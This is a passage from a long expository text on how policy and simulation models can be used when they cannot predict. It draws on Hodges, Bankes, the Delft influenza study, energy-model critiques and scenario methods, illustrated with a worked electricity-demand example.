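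Hodges says that opportunities for such arguments are usually not available at any cost, and he knows of no arguments using bad models whose logic differs from that of his two examples. Such arguments are even harder to make with complicated models, because users find it difficult to see how the parts of a large program interact and have to set a bound in the right direction for every unknown parameter.

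### Suggesting without revealing

People often defend bad models by saying they provide insight. Hodges objects that a bad model "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". He cites a dictionary definition of insight as the power to see into a situation, and argues that a bad model lets its user see only into the model's own assumptions.

Hodges explains how a suggestion may still lead to knowledge. An analyst works out what the assumptions in a model imply. Many implications are obvious. Others conflict with what the analyst believed, and most of these result from errors in the data or code, or from a precise rule the modeller invented to stand for a vague belief. A few survive inspection and are striking. Even then, the analyst has learned only about the assumptions, which Hodges calls "arithmetic, not science". Any evidence for the idea will come from the analyst's next step, which is to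 look at the world.

Craig and colleagues give an example of this from urban planning. In the 1960s, system dynamics models showed that building expensive housing in a city could, under some plausible circumstances, speed up the move to the suburbs. The new housing may raise prices so much that it drives away more people than it attracts. A city council would learn from such a model to study local house prices, but not whether its own project would have this effect.

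A programme manager at RAND told Hodges that a team using a combat model called TAC-SAGE left out of its report any idea from the model that it could not justify by common sense, simpler models or other outside evidence. The same manager was more relaxed about specific numbers. A treaty might require a ratio of American to Soviet arms reductions, and officials might not accept a ratio unless it came from a model. The manager saw no harm in using a model to produce the ratio, provided that the analysts had carefully checked it to their own satisfaction. Hodges objects that this conceals where the number came from.

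Models can also help people think in other settings. RAND built a spreadsheet to help Air Force staff redistribute supplies in wartime. It could propose transfers that an officer would never have considered, including some the officer would be right to reject. The test is whether officers work better with the spreadsheet than without it, and Hodges notes that a poor one could slow them down or misdirect them. A retired pilot said that JANUS, a combat simulation, had given him his first chance to attack a column of tanks. Hodges asks whether the pilot had learned about real tanks or only about a modeller's version of them.

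Hodges also accepts models used only as hypotheses for intellectual exploration, but he had never seen anyone build a policy model without some intention of influencing decisions. Once researchers use a model to state what they believe about the world, they must at least check that it does not contradict those beliefs. An officer may believe, for example, that troops move more slowly over difficult ground. To program this, the modeller has to choose a scale of difficulty and a speed for each level, although the belief does not determine either.

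### The nephew's numbers

If a bad model is only a source of ideas, research teams should judge it by how many good ideas it yields for the money. In an example he admits is slightly facetious, Hodges compares it with a cheaper source. A team prepares briefing charts with blanks where the model's results would go and pays his 15-year-old nephew to fill them in with numbers. The team then discards any set of charts for which it cannot think of a plausible explanation. With the remaining sets, it is in the same logical position as if a combat model had produced the numbers, because it has suggestions and must look elsewhere to find out whether they are true. The nephew would probably produce more unusable charts than the model, but each set would cost far less.

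According to Hodges, modellers usually validated a combat model by checking whether its output looked reasonable and changing the model if it did not. The best of them also made rough comparisons with figures such as historical rates of loss. The model's output had therefore been screened in much the same way as the nephew's charts. This is his reply to the objection that the model's numbers follow from assumptions about combat, whereas the nephew's follow from nothing.

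This is a strong reply if modellers adjust a large program until they can explain its results, but it is weaker against a small model. A planner who gets 14.8 from the demand model can trace it to the growth rate, the ceiling and the shape of the curve, and can ask an engineer about each. Nobody can usefully ask why the nephew wrote 14.8, because an invented number lacks the assumptions that, by Hodges' own account, even a bad model reveals. The comparison is best taken as a warning about models too large for their users to trace the results.

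Hodges thinks analysts keep using expensive models for suggestions partly because models sell. Some clients trust a number more if it comes from an elaborate program. They pay a lot for this reassurance, and he suggests they would be better off without the prejudice that makes them need it.

### Selling ideas and training people

A bad model can also be used legitimately to sell an idea. An architect's scale model is bad by Hodges' definition because it differs grossly from a real building, if only in size, but it still shows developers and city officials what a project would look like. A RAND project was designing a spreadsheet to show the US Navy that it could balance spending on transport against spending on stocks of spare parts. Hodges expected the spreadsheet to be a bad model, but thought that even a crude version would help to sell an idea that was unfamiliar in the armed forces.

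Such a model only has to represent the idea and display its benefits. The analyst must also believe that the benefits are real and tell the audience what the model cannot do. For the architect's model, the warning is "do not attempt to live in it". The Navy could more easily forget the equivalent warning about the spreadsheet. An analyst may use the spreadsheet to point out that transport and stocks are alternatives, but an analyst who uses it to estimate how much money a change would save is making a prediction and has to support it as one.

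Energy policy provides an example of the danger. In 1973, within a month of the first oil embargo, President Nixon announced a plan to end American oil imports by 1980. Craig and colleagues reproduce the graph that accompanied it, which had little or no analysis behind it. The curve illustrated a political goal but looked like a forecast. By 1980 imports were higher than in 1973.

Designers sometimes make training models unrealistic on purpose. Telegraph poles passing the side windows of a railway simulator can appear to flicker at certain speeds, which distracts trainee drivers. Some simulators therefore show black and white stripes instead, which are not distracting at any speed. Similarly, US Army brigades train in a large desert area against a resident force that knows the ground and is extremely good at Soviet tactics. The trainers keep this unrealistic advantage so that visiting units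 suffer the consequences of their mistakes.

The test of a training aid is whether it induces the desired behaviour. Hodges points out that serving this purpose makes the Army's desert centre less useful for analysis, because a visiting brigade may lose to an unusually good opponent even if its equipment and tactics are sound. The test can also be hard to apply. The centre had cost billions of dollars, and most people considered it the best training available, but a substantial number disagreed, and Hodges doubted that facts would ever settle the question.

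### What varied inputs can support

Scenario analysts often run a model many times with different inputs and look for a policy that does well in all the runs. Hodges discusses a closely related practice, the a fortiori argument, in which the analyst has to show that the differences between reality and the model favour the chosen policy. The analyst might try to show this by moving the model's parameters towards more realistic values and checking whether the policy does even better. Hodges allows this if unknown parameter values are the model's only fault. If the model has another fault that casts doubt on its response to new values, the extra runs do not support the conclusion.

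In the demand model, the S-shaped curve only rises whenever the growth rate is positive and the ceiling is above today's demand. An analyst could try a million such combinations of growth rate and ceiling without finding a single year in which demand fell. These runs are no evidence that a rival technology or a new law won't reduce demand, because the equation rules out any fall. They would still seem to support a large power line, since in every run a line that filled up would stay full.

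Some faults in the equations are less serious. The demand model also ignores the difference between weekdays and weekends, but this hardly matters when comparing growth rates over forty years, so an analyst could still reasonably vary the parameters. For each omission, though, someone has to explain from knowledge of the world why it is harmless, because running the model again cannot show that.

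Hodges thought it rare for a policy model to be wrong only in its parameters. If he is right, analysts can seldom infer from a policy's success in every run that it will succeed in reality. They can still use the runs as suggestions. For example, if the large line does badly whenever growth is slow, the planner has a reason to look for evidence about the growth rate. This is close to Bankes' view that analysts should run many versions of a model without treating any run as a prediction.

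### When extra strength makes the result worse

Arguments from a boundary also require the analyst to know which changes are favourable. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, showed that this can be hard to know even in a simple combat model. In their model, each side decides whether to send reinforcements according to the state of the battle. Giving one side more capability sometimes made its outcome worse. They found that such reversals could be widespread and related them to mathematical chaos, in which tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. They also showed that larger, more complex models can behave the same way.

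An invented battle shows how rules of this kind can produce reversals. Red starts with 100 soldiers, and Blue has a reserve of 40 besides its starting force. Each morning Blue's commander calculates the ratio of Red's soldiers to Blue's. If it is above 2.2, Blue withdraws. If it is between 2.0 and 2.2, the commander calls up the reserve, which arrives at once. During the day, Blue's losses are 20 per cent of Red's morning strength, and Red's losses are 30 per cent of Blue's morning strength.

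| Blue's starting force | Day of decision | Red soldiers per Blue soldier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.00 | Reserve arrives and Blue wins |
| 55 | 2 | 2.39 | Blue withdraws |
| 60 | 2 | 2.05 | Reserve arrives and Blue wins |
| 65 | 3 | 2.32 | Blue withdraws |

With 50 soldiers, Blue is so badly outnumbered that the reserve comes immediately. With 55, the commander sees no need for the reserve, and Blue fights the first day without it. By the next morning Blue has 35 soldiers against 83.5 and has to retreat. An analyst who compared starting forces of 50 and 55 would conclude that extra soldiers do harm, while one who compared 55 and 60 would conclude that they help.

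In this case, a modeller could remove the reversals with a more sensible rule for the reserve. Dewar and colleagues report that reversals are harder to remove when they come from chaos. Their result matters because many modellers who do not trust a model to predict a battle's outcome still trust it to show which of two weapons is better. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* also appeared as a journal article, and the 1997 version states that such comparisons require that adding to a side's strength never leaves it worse off.

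The JANUS argument depends on a similar assumption. If JANUS contained reversals like those in the invented battle, a new weapon might lose in one run and win in another under slightly harsher conditions. Analysts who rejected the weapon after the first run would have mistaken a side effect of the rules for a weakness of the weapon. Running only the best and worst cases would not prevent this mistake, because the winner can change several times between them.

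Hodges knew of the finding and saw it as a problem for anyone who uses a model to summarise beliefs. Each rule in a combat model may match the modeller's beliefs, while the rules together produce results the modeller finds absurd. He argues that modellers who stop worrying about such results because they have decided that real combat is chaotic must either show that it is or admit that they have changed the beliefs they were judging the model against.

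Other modellers considered adding randomness to the rules. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, showed that this is not a simple remedy, because the results may depend heavily on where the modeller adds randomness and how much.

The demand model does not have this problem. With the starting level fixed, a higher growth rate or a higher ceiling always gives higher demand at every later date, so the extreme values of the two parameters give the extreme values of demand. An analyst can prove this for a model with one equation and two parameters, but few people could do the same for a large simulation, which is another reason to base arguments from a boundary on simple models.

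### From combat to energy

Most of Hodges' evidence comes from examples supplied by colleagues at RAND, many of them unnamed and nearly all working on military problems. The examples make the six uses credible, but we cannot tell from them how often analysts keep to these uses or how often the uses succeed. Hodges comes closest to measuring success with the early results for DRIVE. He calls his theory "obviously incomplete".

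Craig and colleagues applied Hodges's list to a civilian subject by combining it with another researcher's work on energy studies. They arrived at seven uses for long-range energy forecasts, none of which requires an accurate prediction. Some of Hodges's uses apply easily to energy. A model that divides energy consumption by sector can expose gaps in the data, and a mismatch between recorded supply and recorded use may reveal reporting errors. Teachers have used *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study based on a simulation of world population and resources, to show students how complex systems can behave unexpectedly.

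The new use is communication. For instance, a model of a developing country's population could give experts on health, literacy and nutrition a common framework. Craig and colleagues would judge the model by whether those experts understood one another better afterwards.

The energy list also widens the selling of ideas to include "achieving political ends". Officials may commission a study to delay a decision, or to lend technical respectability to one they have made for other reasons. People do use forecasts in these ways, but Hodges' standard of clean logic would not make such uses legitimate. The list therefore mixes how people use models with how they should use them.

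Instead of the a fortiori argument, Craig and colleagues use a looser category, bounds on possible outcomes. Their example is a 1973 American Physical Society study, which started from physical limits such as the laws of thermodynamics and found great potential for using energy more efficiently. Such limits are much more secure than an economic model, but they rule out only the impossible, so a planner cannot use them to predict how much of the potential saving people will achieve.

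A bound based on behaviour can be more informative but is more easily violated. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so electricity demand for cooling had little room to grow. This reasoning helped the California Energy Commission correctly predict that growth in electricity demand would slow. Craig and colleagues point out that the argument could have failed if people had built larger houses than expected or cooled them more.

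Clarke and Primo, in *Modernizing Political Science*, offer political scientists a classification of their own for the uses of models.

### Models that predict a little

Hodges contrasts validated models, which analysts can often trust to turn inputs into realistic outputs, with bad models, which can only offer suggestions or serve some other limited purpose. This division largely leaves out models that are partly right. In 1996 a RAND team that included Dewar, Bankes and Hodges published a finer classification in *Credible Uses of the Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS) System*, a report on networked military simulators.

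Millar, Blake and colleagues (2016) describe the classification in *Sources of Unresolvable Uncertainties in Weakly Predictive Distributed Virtual Environments*. It starts with who benefits from a simulation. A simulation that benefits a participant, such as a trainee pilot, is an "experimental stimulus", while one that benefits other people, such as officials choosing a weapon, is an "analytic aid".

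The 1996 team divided analytic aids by how well they predict. Non-predictive aids, such as programs that record events, do not have to match the world closely. Strongly predictive models have forecast outcomes with high accuracy. Weakly predictive models fall between them. They have moderate to high uncertainty in their parameters or structure, or uncertainty that nobody can resolve, but they still describe some elements of the real system. Millar and colleagues think most simulations used as analytic aids are probably weakly predictive.

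RAND researchers also applied the approach to Army experiments that combined live exercises with simulations. In *Improving the Analytic Contribution of Advanced Warfighting Experiments*, Lucas, Bankes and Vye (1998) used it to link the simulations explicitly to the decisions they were supposed to inform.

The middle category is more realistic than a choice between prediction and suggestion, but it also makes it easier to claim too much. Millar and colleagues warn analysts not to overstate the credibility of weakly predictive simulations, whose outputs may be wrong even when they help researchers form hypotheses. The category also does not specify a margin of error. The demand model fits it in year 20, when the curves with and without a ceiling still nearly agree. By year 60 the curves are so far apart that the planner can use them only as suggestions.

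## Running a model many times instead of once

An analyst who does not know which version of a model is right can run many versions and look for conclusions that hold in all of them. Bankes argued for this practice, which he called exploratory modelling, in 1992 and again in the journal article *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). There he defined it as using computational experiments to help people reason about systems with significant uncertainty, and wrote that people often confuse it with building knowledge into a model to make predictions.

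### A run as an experiment

Bankes illustrates the predictive habit with a fictional example. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, order a combat simulation to help them decide which weapons to buy. The programmers include every factor that might affect a battle, and the program grows to several million lines. Setting up its hundreds of thousands of inputs takes so long that the staff can run only a few cases. Critics find unrealistic results and show that a small change occasionally reverses the outcome. Eventually the officers abandon the simulation and start work on a replacement.

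Bankes did not think size or poor software explained such failures. Programs that simulated wind tunnels and nuclear explosions were also very large, and some were written in primitive languages, but they succeeded because engineers could check their predictions by experiment. Modellers without such a check tend to judge a model by how complete it is, so they keep adding detail, which Bankes called "false-reductionism". He asked whether a model that fails to predict many cases is more useful than one that fails to predict only a few.

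In exploratory modelling, a run is an experiment on the model, showing what would happen if a particular set of assumptions were true. The result of a study is an argument from assumptions to a conclusion. Model runs may supply some of its steps, though the finished argument may not mention a model. Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through details too complicated to keep in their heads. Working an argument out on a blackboard doesn't make it more credible, and he thinks the same is true of a computer.

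The aim is to find conclusions that hold in every plausible model. These are much harder to support than a claim that something could happen. If an official insists that electricity demand cannot exceed 50 units by year 40, one plausible run that reaches 73 is enough to challenge the claim. The official must then explain why that run's assumptions are wrong. But to show that demand never exceeds 50 in any plausible model, an analyst would have to examine all of them, and there are usually infinitely many.

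### Checking the strategy instead of the model

If no single model is right, testing any one of them cannot show that the study is sound. A RAND paper, *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994), therefore proposes that researchers validate their research strategy by checking the ensemble of models, how they sample from it, and the logic that connects the runs to the study's conclusions.

The electricity planner's study could fail any of these checks. The ensemble would be too narrow if it included only S-shaped curves, since other shapes are also plausible. The sampling would be poor if the analysts tried only slow growth. Even if both were good, the logic would fail if the analysts concluded that demand would probably pass 10 because it did so in most runs. That proportion depends on which runs they chose to make.

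*Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, a later paper by Bankes, describes how a carmaker used an ensemble. The company had to make a billion-dollar choice between six product programmes. A conventional forecast favoured one, but that forecast depended on assumptions about consumer taste, exchange rates and the price of oil over the next 7 to 12 years. Managers who preferred another programme could easily describe plausible futures in which theirs did better.

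The analysts combined models from the company's technical departments into software that generated scenarios. They plotted each programme's results for many combinations of production cost and total demand. No programme was best in every combination. Bankes reports that the plots helped engineers, marketers and financial staff talk to one another, because a manager could point to the part of a plot that caused concern. This is some evidence that the method improves discussion, but it does not show that the company made a better choice.

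Bankes acknowledges that any claim about a whole ensemble generalizes from a finite number of runs. The software therefore lets users look for cases that contradict an apparent pattern, and it can search for them automatically. A conclusion that has survived a determined search for counter-examples deserves more confidence than one that simply held in the runs the analysts made.

### Setting up the runs

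Pruyt, Kwakkel and Hamarat (2013), in *Doing more with Models*, describe the procedure they use at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. When they want to see the whole range of possible behaviour, they work roughly as follows:

1. Define the decision and list the uncertainties that bear on it, including outside trends such as the price of oil.
2. Set a range for each uncertain input.
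3. Build one or more small, fast models, with alternative equations where the structure is in doubt.
4. Choose a sampling design, which determines the combinations of inputs to run.
5. Run the model for each combination and store the inputs with the results.
6. Plot the results, look for distinct kinds of behaviour and find out which inputs matter most.

The ranges should usually be wider than those in a routine sensitivity analysis, in which modellers make small changes to a best estimate. Pruyt and Kwakkel give the population of the Netherlands as an example in *A Bright Future for System Dynamics* (2012). It was about 16.67 million in 2011, so a sensitivity analysis might test a figure 10 per cent higher. To explore uncertainty about the population fifty years ahead, they would cover the whole range from 14 to 24 million. They might also set the population to zero, but only to check that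 the equations still behaved sensibly.

Analysts can treat a part of the model's structure that they are unsure about as another input. For example, a switch could include a rival technology in a demand model when set to 1 and leave it out when set to 0. Trends can be inputs too, so one setting could make appliances 1 per cent more efficient every year and another could keep their efficiency constant.

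Running a model many times is easier when the model is small. Bankes recommends starting with a coarse model, finding the inputs that affect the decision and adding detail only there. He also wants analysts to build each model around a particular question, because a general-purpose model makes some questions easy to ask and others almost impossible. Outsiders can also understand small models. One of Bigelow and Davis's principles for uncertain models is that experts in the subject should be able to understand them.

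### Nine runs of the demand model

The planner's best estimates were a growth rate r of 0.10 and a ceiling K of 20, which gave a demand of 14.8 in year 40. Suppose that the analysts now consider growth rates from 0.06 to 0.14 and ceilings from 20 to 500 plausible. Three values of each input make nine combinations, with these results for year 40:

| Growth rate | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 500 |
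|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| 0.10 | 14.8 | 35.5 | 49.3 |
| 0.14 | 18.7 | 73.2 | 175.7 |

An analyst who changed one input at a time from the best estimate would see only the first column and the middle row, where the highest figure is 49.3. Changing both inputs together raises demand to 175.7, more than three times as much.

The two inputs reinforce each other. Faster growth alone raises demand by only 26 per cent, because demand soon approaches the ceiling of 20. Raising the ceiling to 500 alone multiplies demand by 3.3, because growth at 0.10 is too slow to bring demand near 500 within forty years. Together, the two changes multiply demand by nearly 12, compared with about 4.2 if their effects were independent, because the higher ceiling allows fast growth to continue for longer.

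The result of varying one input at a time also depends on the starting point. If the best estimate had been 0.10 and 100, the same method would have reached 73.2. Pruyt and colleagues at Delft call such findings "local" because an input that hardly matters near one set of values may matter a great deal near another.

Because demand in this model always rises with both inputs, the two extreme runs give the full range. Bankes warns that in less well-behaved models a continuous range of inputs can produce several separate ranges of outputs, so testing only the extremes may miss important results in between.

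### Grids, samples and searches

A full grid, which tests every combination of the chosen values, reveals interactions like this one but quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. With n inputs and k values of each, it needs kⁿ runs, while varying one input at a time needs only 1 + n(k − 1). The difference is small for the demand model but very large for a model with 19 uncertain inputs, such as one the Delft researchers used to study influenza.

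| Design | Runs for 2 inputs | Runs for 19 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, three values each | 5 | 39 |
| Full grid, two values each | 4 | 524,288 |
| Full grid, three values each | 9 | 1,162,261,467 |
| Latin hypercube | Analyst's choice | Analyst's choice |

If each run took a minute, the largest grid would take about 2,200 years. A Latin hypercube sample avoids this growth because the analyst chooses the number of runs in advance. For N runs, the computer divides the range of each input into N equal slices, takes one value from each slice, and combines the values at random across inputs. The sample covers the full range of every input but only a few of the possible combinations.

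A sample of four runs shows how this works. The range of growth rates splits into four slices with midpoints of 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13, and the range of ceilings into four with midpoints of 80, 200, 320 and 440. One random pairing gives these results:

| Growth rate | Ceiling | Demand in year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 320 | 15.7 |
| 0.09 | 80 | 25.3 |
| 0.11 | 440 | 68.9 |
| 0.13 | 200 | 95.3 |

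Four runs tested four values of each input, whereas the grid needed nine runs to test three. However, the sample missed the combination of fast growth and a high ceiling, so its highest figure is 95.3 instead of 175.7. More runs would help, but such extreme combinations are harder to hit when there are more inputs. If an extreme outcome requires each of five inputs to lie in the worst tenth of its range, only about one random run in 100,000 will produce it.

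A grid can also mislead, because it leaves gaps between its values. If the analysts apply Beven and Lane's test to the nine runs, again with a reading of 4.4 in year 15, only two pass. Both have a growth rate of 0.10, and they give 35.5 and 49.3 in year 40. The analysts might conclude that demand will end up between 35 and 50. But the curve with a growth rate of 0.112 and a ceiling of 20, which is not in the grid, also passes the test and gives only 16.5 in year 40.

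To find extreme cases, analysts can use a directed search instead of random sampling. They define a target, such as the largest number of deaths, and an optimisation program repeatedly adjusts the inputs to get closer to it. Pruyt and colleagues report that such searches on their influenza model found outcomes worse than any in a random sample of 20,000 runs. They use this result to answer system dynamicists who had criticised the many-run approach as brute force, and argue that the number of runs matters less than choosing a method that suits the question. They also warn against planning only for the worst case, which may call for a completely different response from almost every other outbreak.

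### The Delft influenza study

In April 2009 health authorities in Mexico and the United States reported a new strain of influenza. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control tentatively estimated that 17 per cent of Mexican patients died. The estimate fell to 4 per cent by 8 May and to between 0.4 and 1.8 per cent by 12 June. Governments had to decide how much vaccine to order while such basic estimates were still changing.

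Pruyt and Hamarat (2010), in *The Influenza A(H1N1)v Pandemic*, describe a model they developed in May 2009 to explore how the pandemic might unfold. It has two regions, a "Western World" of 600 million people and the densely populated part of the developing world. People who catch the disease move from a susceptible group to an infected group, and then either recover or die. The number of new infections depends on how many people are susceptible, how often they meet others, how many of those others are infected and how easily the disease passes between them. In the model, immunity also rises and falls with the seasons, and people reduce their contacts as the outbreak grows.

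The researchers identified 19 uncertain inputs. They first varied related inputs separately, trying 20 values in each case, and found that the results were very sensitive to recovery time and to the share of people with permanent immunity. They rejected a full grid of all 19 inputs because even two values of each would have required about half a million runs. Instead they built a grid from seven inputs, six with five values and one with three, for 46,875 combinations. This covered those seven in detail but left the other inputs fixed, including the fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die).

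For the main analysis they used a Latin hypercube with 17 inputs and 20,000 runs. They left out two delays that earlier runs had shown to be unimportant. Some of the ranges for the Western region were:

| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of infected people who die | 0.01% | 10% |
| Chance of infection per close contact | 0% | 10% |
| Close contacts per person per month | 10 | 200 |
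| Recovery time in months | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of people with permanent immunity | 0% | 50% |

Without vaccination or other measures, 43.7 per cent of the runs ended with more than 600,000 deaths in the Western region, or 0.1 per cent of its population. Pruyt and Hamarat say it would be unsound to read this as a probability, and the range for the fatality ratio shows why. The computer sampled evenly between 0.01 and 10 per cent, so three-quarters of the runs had a fatality ratio above 2.5 per cent. By August the European centre's figure for the United Kingdom was 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. It takes 12 million infections to cause 600,000 deaths if 5 per cent of patients die, but 300 million if 0.2 per cent do.

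Sampling the same range differently would have changed the share of catastrophic runs. If the researchers had given equal weight to each tenfold step (0.01 to 0.1 per cent, 0.1 to 1 per cent and so on), only 20 per cent of the runs would have had a fatality ratio above 2.5 per cent. *Towards an Analytical Framework for Experimental Design in Exploratory Modeling* (Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan, 2018) lists how the uncertainties are defined and how they are sampled among the choices that determine which experiments a study contains.

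Values drawn from separate ranges can also combine into doubtful cases. A person with 200 contacts a month, a 10 per cent chance of passing on the disease at each contact and an illness lasting 0.8 months would infect 16 others if everyone were susceptible. In May 2009 the European centre estimated the comparable figure at between 1 and 2. The researchers chose wide ranges because they were interested in catastrophes, but they could have been stricter and discarded combinations that contradicted the centre's estimate.

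They then repeated the 20,000 runs with different policies. One fixed policy vaccinated 70 per cent of the Western population and halved people's contacts until the vaccine was ready. An adaptive policy vaccinated 60 per cent if the disease proved very deadly and 20 per cent otherwise, and reduced contacts according to how deadly and widespread it was. The table gives the percentage of runs in which deaths exceeded each share of the Western population:

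| Policy | Above 0.1% | Above 1% | Above 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| Fixed | 19.5 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Adaptive | 34.9 | 16.1 | 4.4 |

The fixed policy prevented more catastrophic outcomes, but it would have disrupted society for months during a mild outbreak. Pruyt and Hamarat considered that disruption too great and favoured adaptive policies, while acknowledging that the version they tested still left catastrophic outbreaks. The table is not enough to choose between the policies, because it omits the harm caused by the restrictions.

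In the worst runs, the outbreak often peaked within the first few months, before any vaccine could be ready. Even vaccinating everybody once one was ready would not have prevented those deaths, so governments also needed a way to slow the spread immediately. This conclusion is more secure because it depends on how long a vaccine takes to produce, not on how many of the 20,000 runs were catastrophic. It is the kind of argument Bankes had in mind, since an official can check it without studying the model.

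The 2009 pandemic was no deadlier than yearly influenza. This does not contradict the study, but it does little to confirm it either, because the study's runs ranged from mild outbreaks to catastrophes and almost any outcome would have fallen within that range. Evidence for a study of this kind has to come from its assumptions and reasoning.

### Many runs with the same mistake

A thousand runs of a model with the wrong structure all contain the same error. Hodges' objection to varying only the parameters therefore applies to exploratory modelling too. The influenza model assumes that everybody within a region has the same risk. Pruyt and Hamarat call this assumption "certainly wrong", because age and risk groups matter in real epidemics. They judge it acceptable for a quick exploration but not for deciding which groups to vaccinate. If a disease spread mainly among schoolchildren, none of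 the 20,000 runs could show that closing schools worked better than reducing everybody's contacts by the same total amount.

Defenders of the method reply that an ensemble should include several model structures. Pruyt and Hamarat could switch parts of their model on and off, and when they removed immunity, outbreaks tended to be faster and stronger. In a later paper, Pruyt and colleagues say that this kind of work rarely uses a single model, and that they used one in the influenza example for simplicity. They prefer to build separate models for people who see a problem differently, then look for policies that everyone finds acceptable.

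The demand model shows how much another structure can add. Suppose that demand follows the S-shaped curve until year 25, when a rival technology arrives and demand begins to fall by 5 per cent a year. A third structure has no ceiling at all. With the same growth rates and ceilings as before, the results for year 40 are:

| Structure | Runs | Lowest demand | Highest demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve | 9 | 7.3 | 175.7 |
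| S-shaped curve with a rival from year 25 | 9 | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| No ceiling | 3 | 11.0 | 270.4 |

Demand never falls on the S-shaped curve, and it reaches 10 by year 40 in eight of the nine runs. With the rival technology, demand passes 10 by year 25 in five runs, but in three of those it falls back below 10 by year 40, so a power line might reach full capacity and later be only half used.

This is a good reply to the claim that extra runs can never expose a structural error, but it has limits. The analysts included a rival technology because they had thought of one. They can divide the range of a growth rate into equal slices and sample them all, but they have no complete list of possible equations to sample from. The three structures also share some assumptions, such as leaving out the price of electricity, so their agreement would not show that the price is unimportant.

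*Climate Models as Economic Guides*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar criticism of models used to weigh the costs and benefits of climate policy. It argues that even the best modelling exercises present structural uncertainty as known and manageable "when it is likely neither", and that their estimates of uncertainty are at best optimistic lower bounds. On this view, the planner's uncertainty about demand is at least as wide as the range from 1.8 to 270.4.

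Adding model structures can also leave the analyst unable to conclude anything. If the ensemble includes every imaginable equation, some run will contradict almost any recommendation. The analyst then has to judge which structures are too implausible to include, and more computing power cannot replace that judgement. A study is more convincing if it lists the structures it excluded and explains why, so that readers who disagree can put them back.

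### Energy models as diagnostic tools

In *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to the models governments use to plan the move away from fossil fuels. They argue that people give these models' projections more authority than the evidence supports. Most studies that explore uncertainty vary only the input data, and even several hundred scenarios can give the false impression that researchers have covered everything.

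Elder and colleagues' case for running a model many times is partly mathematical. If each of N independent inputs can be low, central or high, there are 3ᴺ scenarios, and only one has every input at its central value. As N increases, the typical scenario lies further from that central one, and at least one input is more likely to take an extreme value. With 15 independent, normally distributed inputs, the chance that at least one falls more than two standard deviations from its average is about 50 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for any single input. Elder and colleagues concede that the effect may be weaker in practice, because real inputs are often correlated and a model may be insensitive to some of them.

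These uncertainties belong to the energy system, so a simpler model does not remove them. But it runs faster and is easier to understand, which leaves more time for exploration. Complex models are still useful because unexpected interactions between their many assumptions can suggest new ideas. Elder and colleagues think each model has a point beyond which the loss of exploration and understanding from adding detail outweighs what the detail contributes.

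One proposal is for researchers to use models to explain how a system works. A model might show 20 to 50 per cent more onshore wind power being built when a policy reduces investors' risk. Reporting this as a forecast would claim too much, and reporting it only as a model result would tell officials little about the world. Researchers using the model diagnostically would instead explain that lower risk reduces interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance. Bankers and economists can test that explanation without knowing anything about the model.

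Their main example comes from a study of nuclear power by Cano Renteria, Schwartz and Jenkins (2025). In its model, reactors that could store heat displaced more wind power, batteries and gas plants. The researchers examined the hourly results to find out why. The reactors stored heat in the middle of the day, when solar power was cheap, and used oversized turbines to generate extra electricity when demand was high, which reduced the need for expensive batteries.

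Elder and colleagues want researchers to try seriously to disprove such an explanation before accepting it. The result might come from a programming error, a doubtful input or the way the model represents part of the system, or another explanation might fit equally well. They also ask researchers to state which uncertainties they did not explore, including those that no model can represent. Elder and colleagues know of no study, including their own, that fully combines exploration, explanation and communication in this way, so the framework is still mainly a proposal.

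In the nine demand runs, a high ceiling makes little difference when growth is slow, because few people have adopted the new use by year 40. The planner could investigate this by studying how quickly households took up earlier appliances. Even with this explanation, the planner has to decide which runs deserve attention before choosing whether to build a power line for 15 units or for 176.

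## Choosing a few plausible, high-impact scenarios

The demand model alone produced 21 runs once the analysts had tried three structures, and the Delft influenza study produced 20,000 for each policy. A board approving a power line cannot discuss that many futures, and a plot of all of them does not show why some turned out badly. Analysts therefore reduce the runs to a handful of scenarios. This is hard, according to Steinmann (2024), because the set should summarise the developments that matter to the decision, while each scenario should be plausible and distinct from the others.

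*The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) lists more than two dozen techniques for developing scenarios. In the best-known technique, people write a few stories about the future, often without running a model. A newer technique uses a program to search model runs for the conditions that lead to bad outcomes.

### Stories about a few driving forces

Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s, helped make scenarios a tool for thinking about events without precedent. Planners at the oil company Shell adapted them for business and in the early 1970s wrote stories in which oil producers restricted supply and raised prices. In *Dynamic scenario discovery under deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt call Shell's approach the "Intuitive Logic" school and distinguish it from a French school and from one at RAND that modified trends with probabilities.

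Scenario analysis usually starts from a decision. A group lists the forces that could affect it, picks the few that are both important and uncertain, and writes a story for each combination of outcomes. Two forces with two outcomes each give four stories, which is about as many as people can comfortably compare.

The electricity planner might choose the growth rate and the ceiling as the two forces. Taking the lowest and highest values of each from the nine runs gives these stories:

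| Story | Demand in year 40 |
|---|---|
| Slow growth, low ceiling | 7.3 |
| Slow growth, high ceiling | 10.8 |
| Fast growth, low ceiling | 18.7 |
| Fast growth, high ceiling | 175.7 |

The planner would then explain how each future came about. In the last one, equipment might become cheap within a few years and factories might find uses for it that nobody had foreseen.

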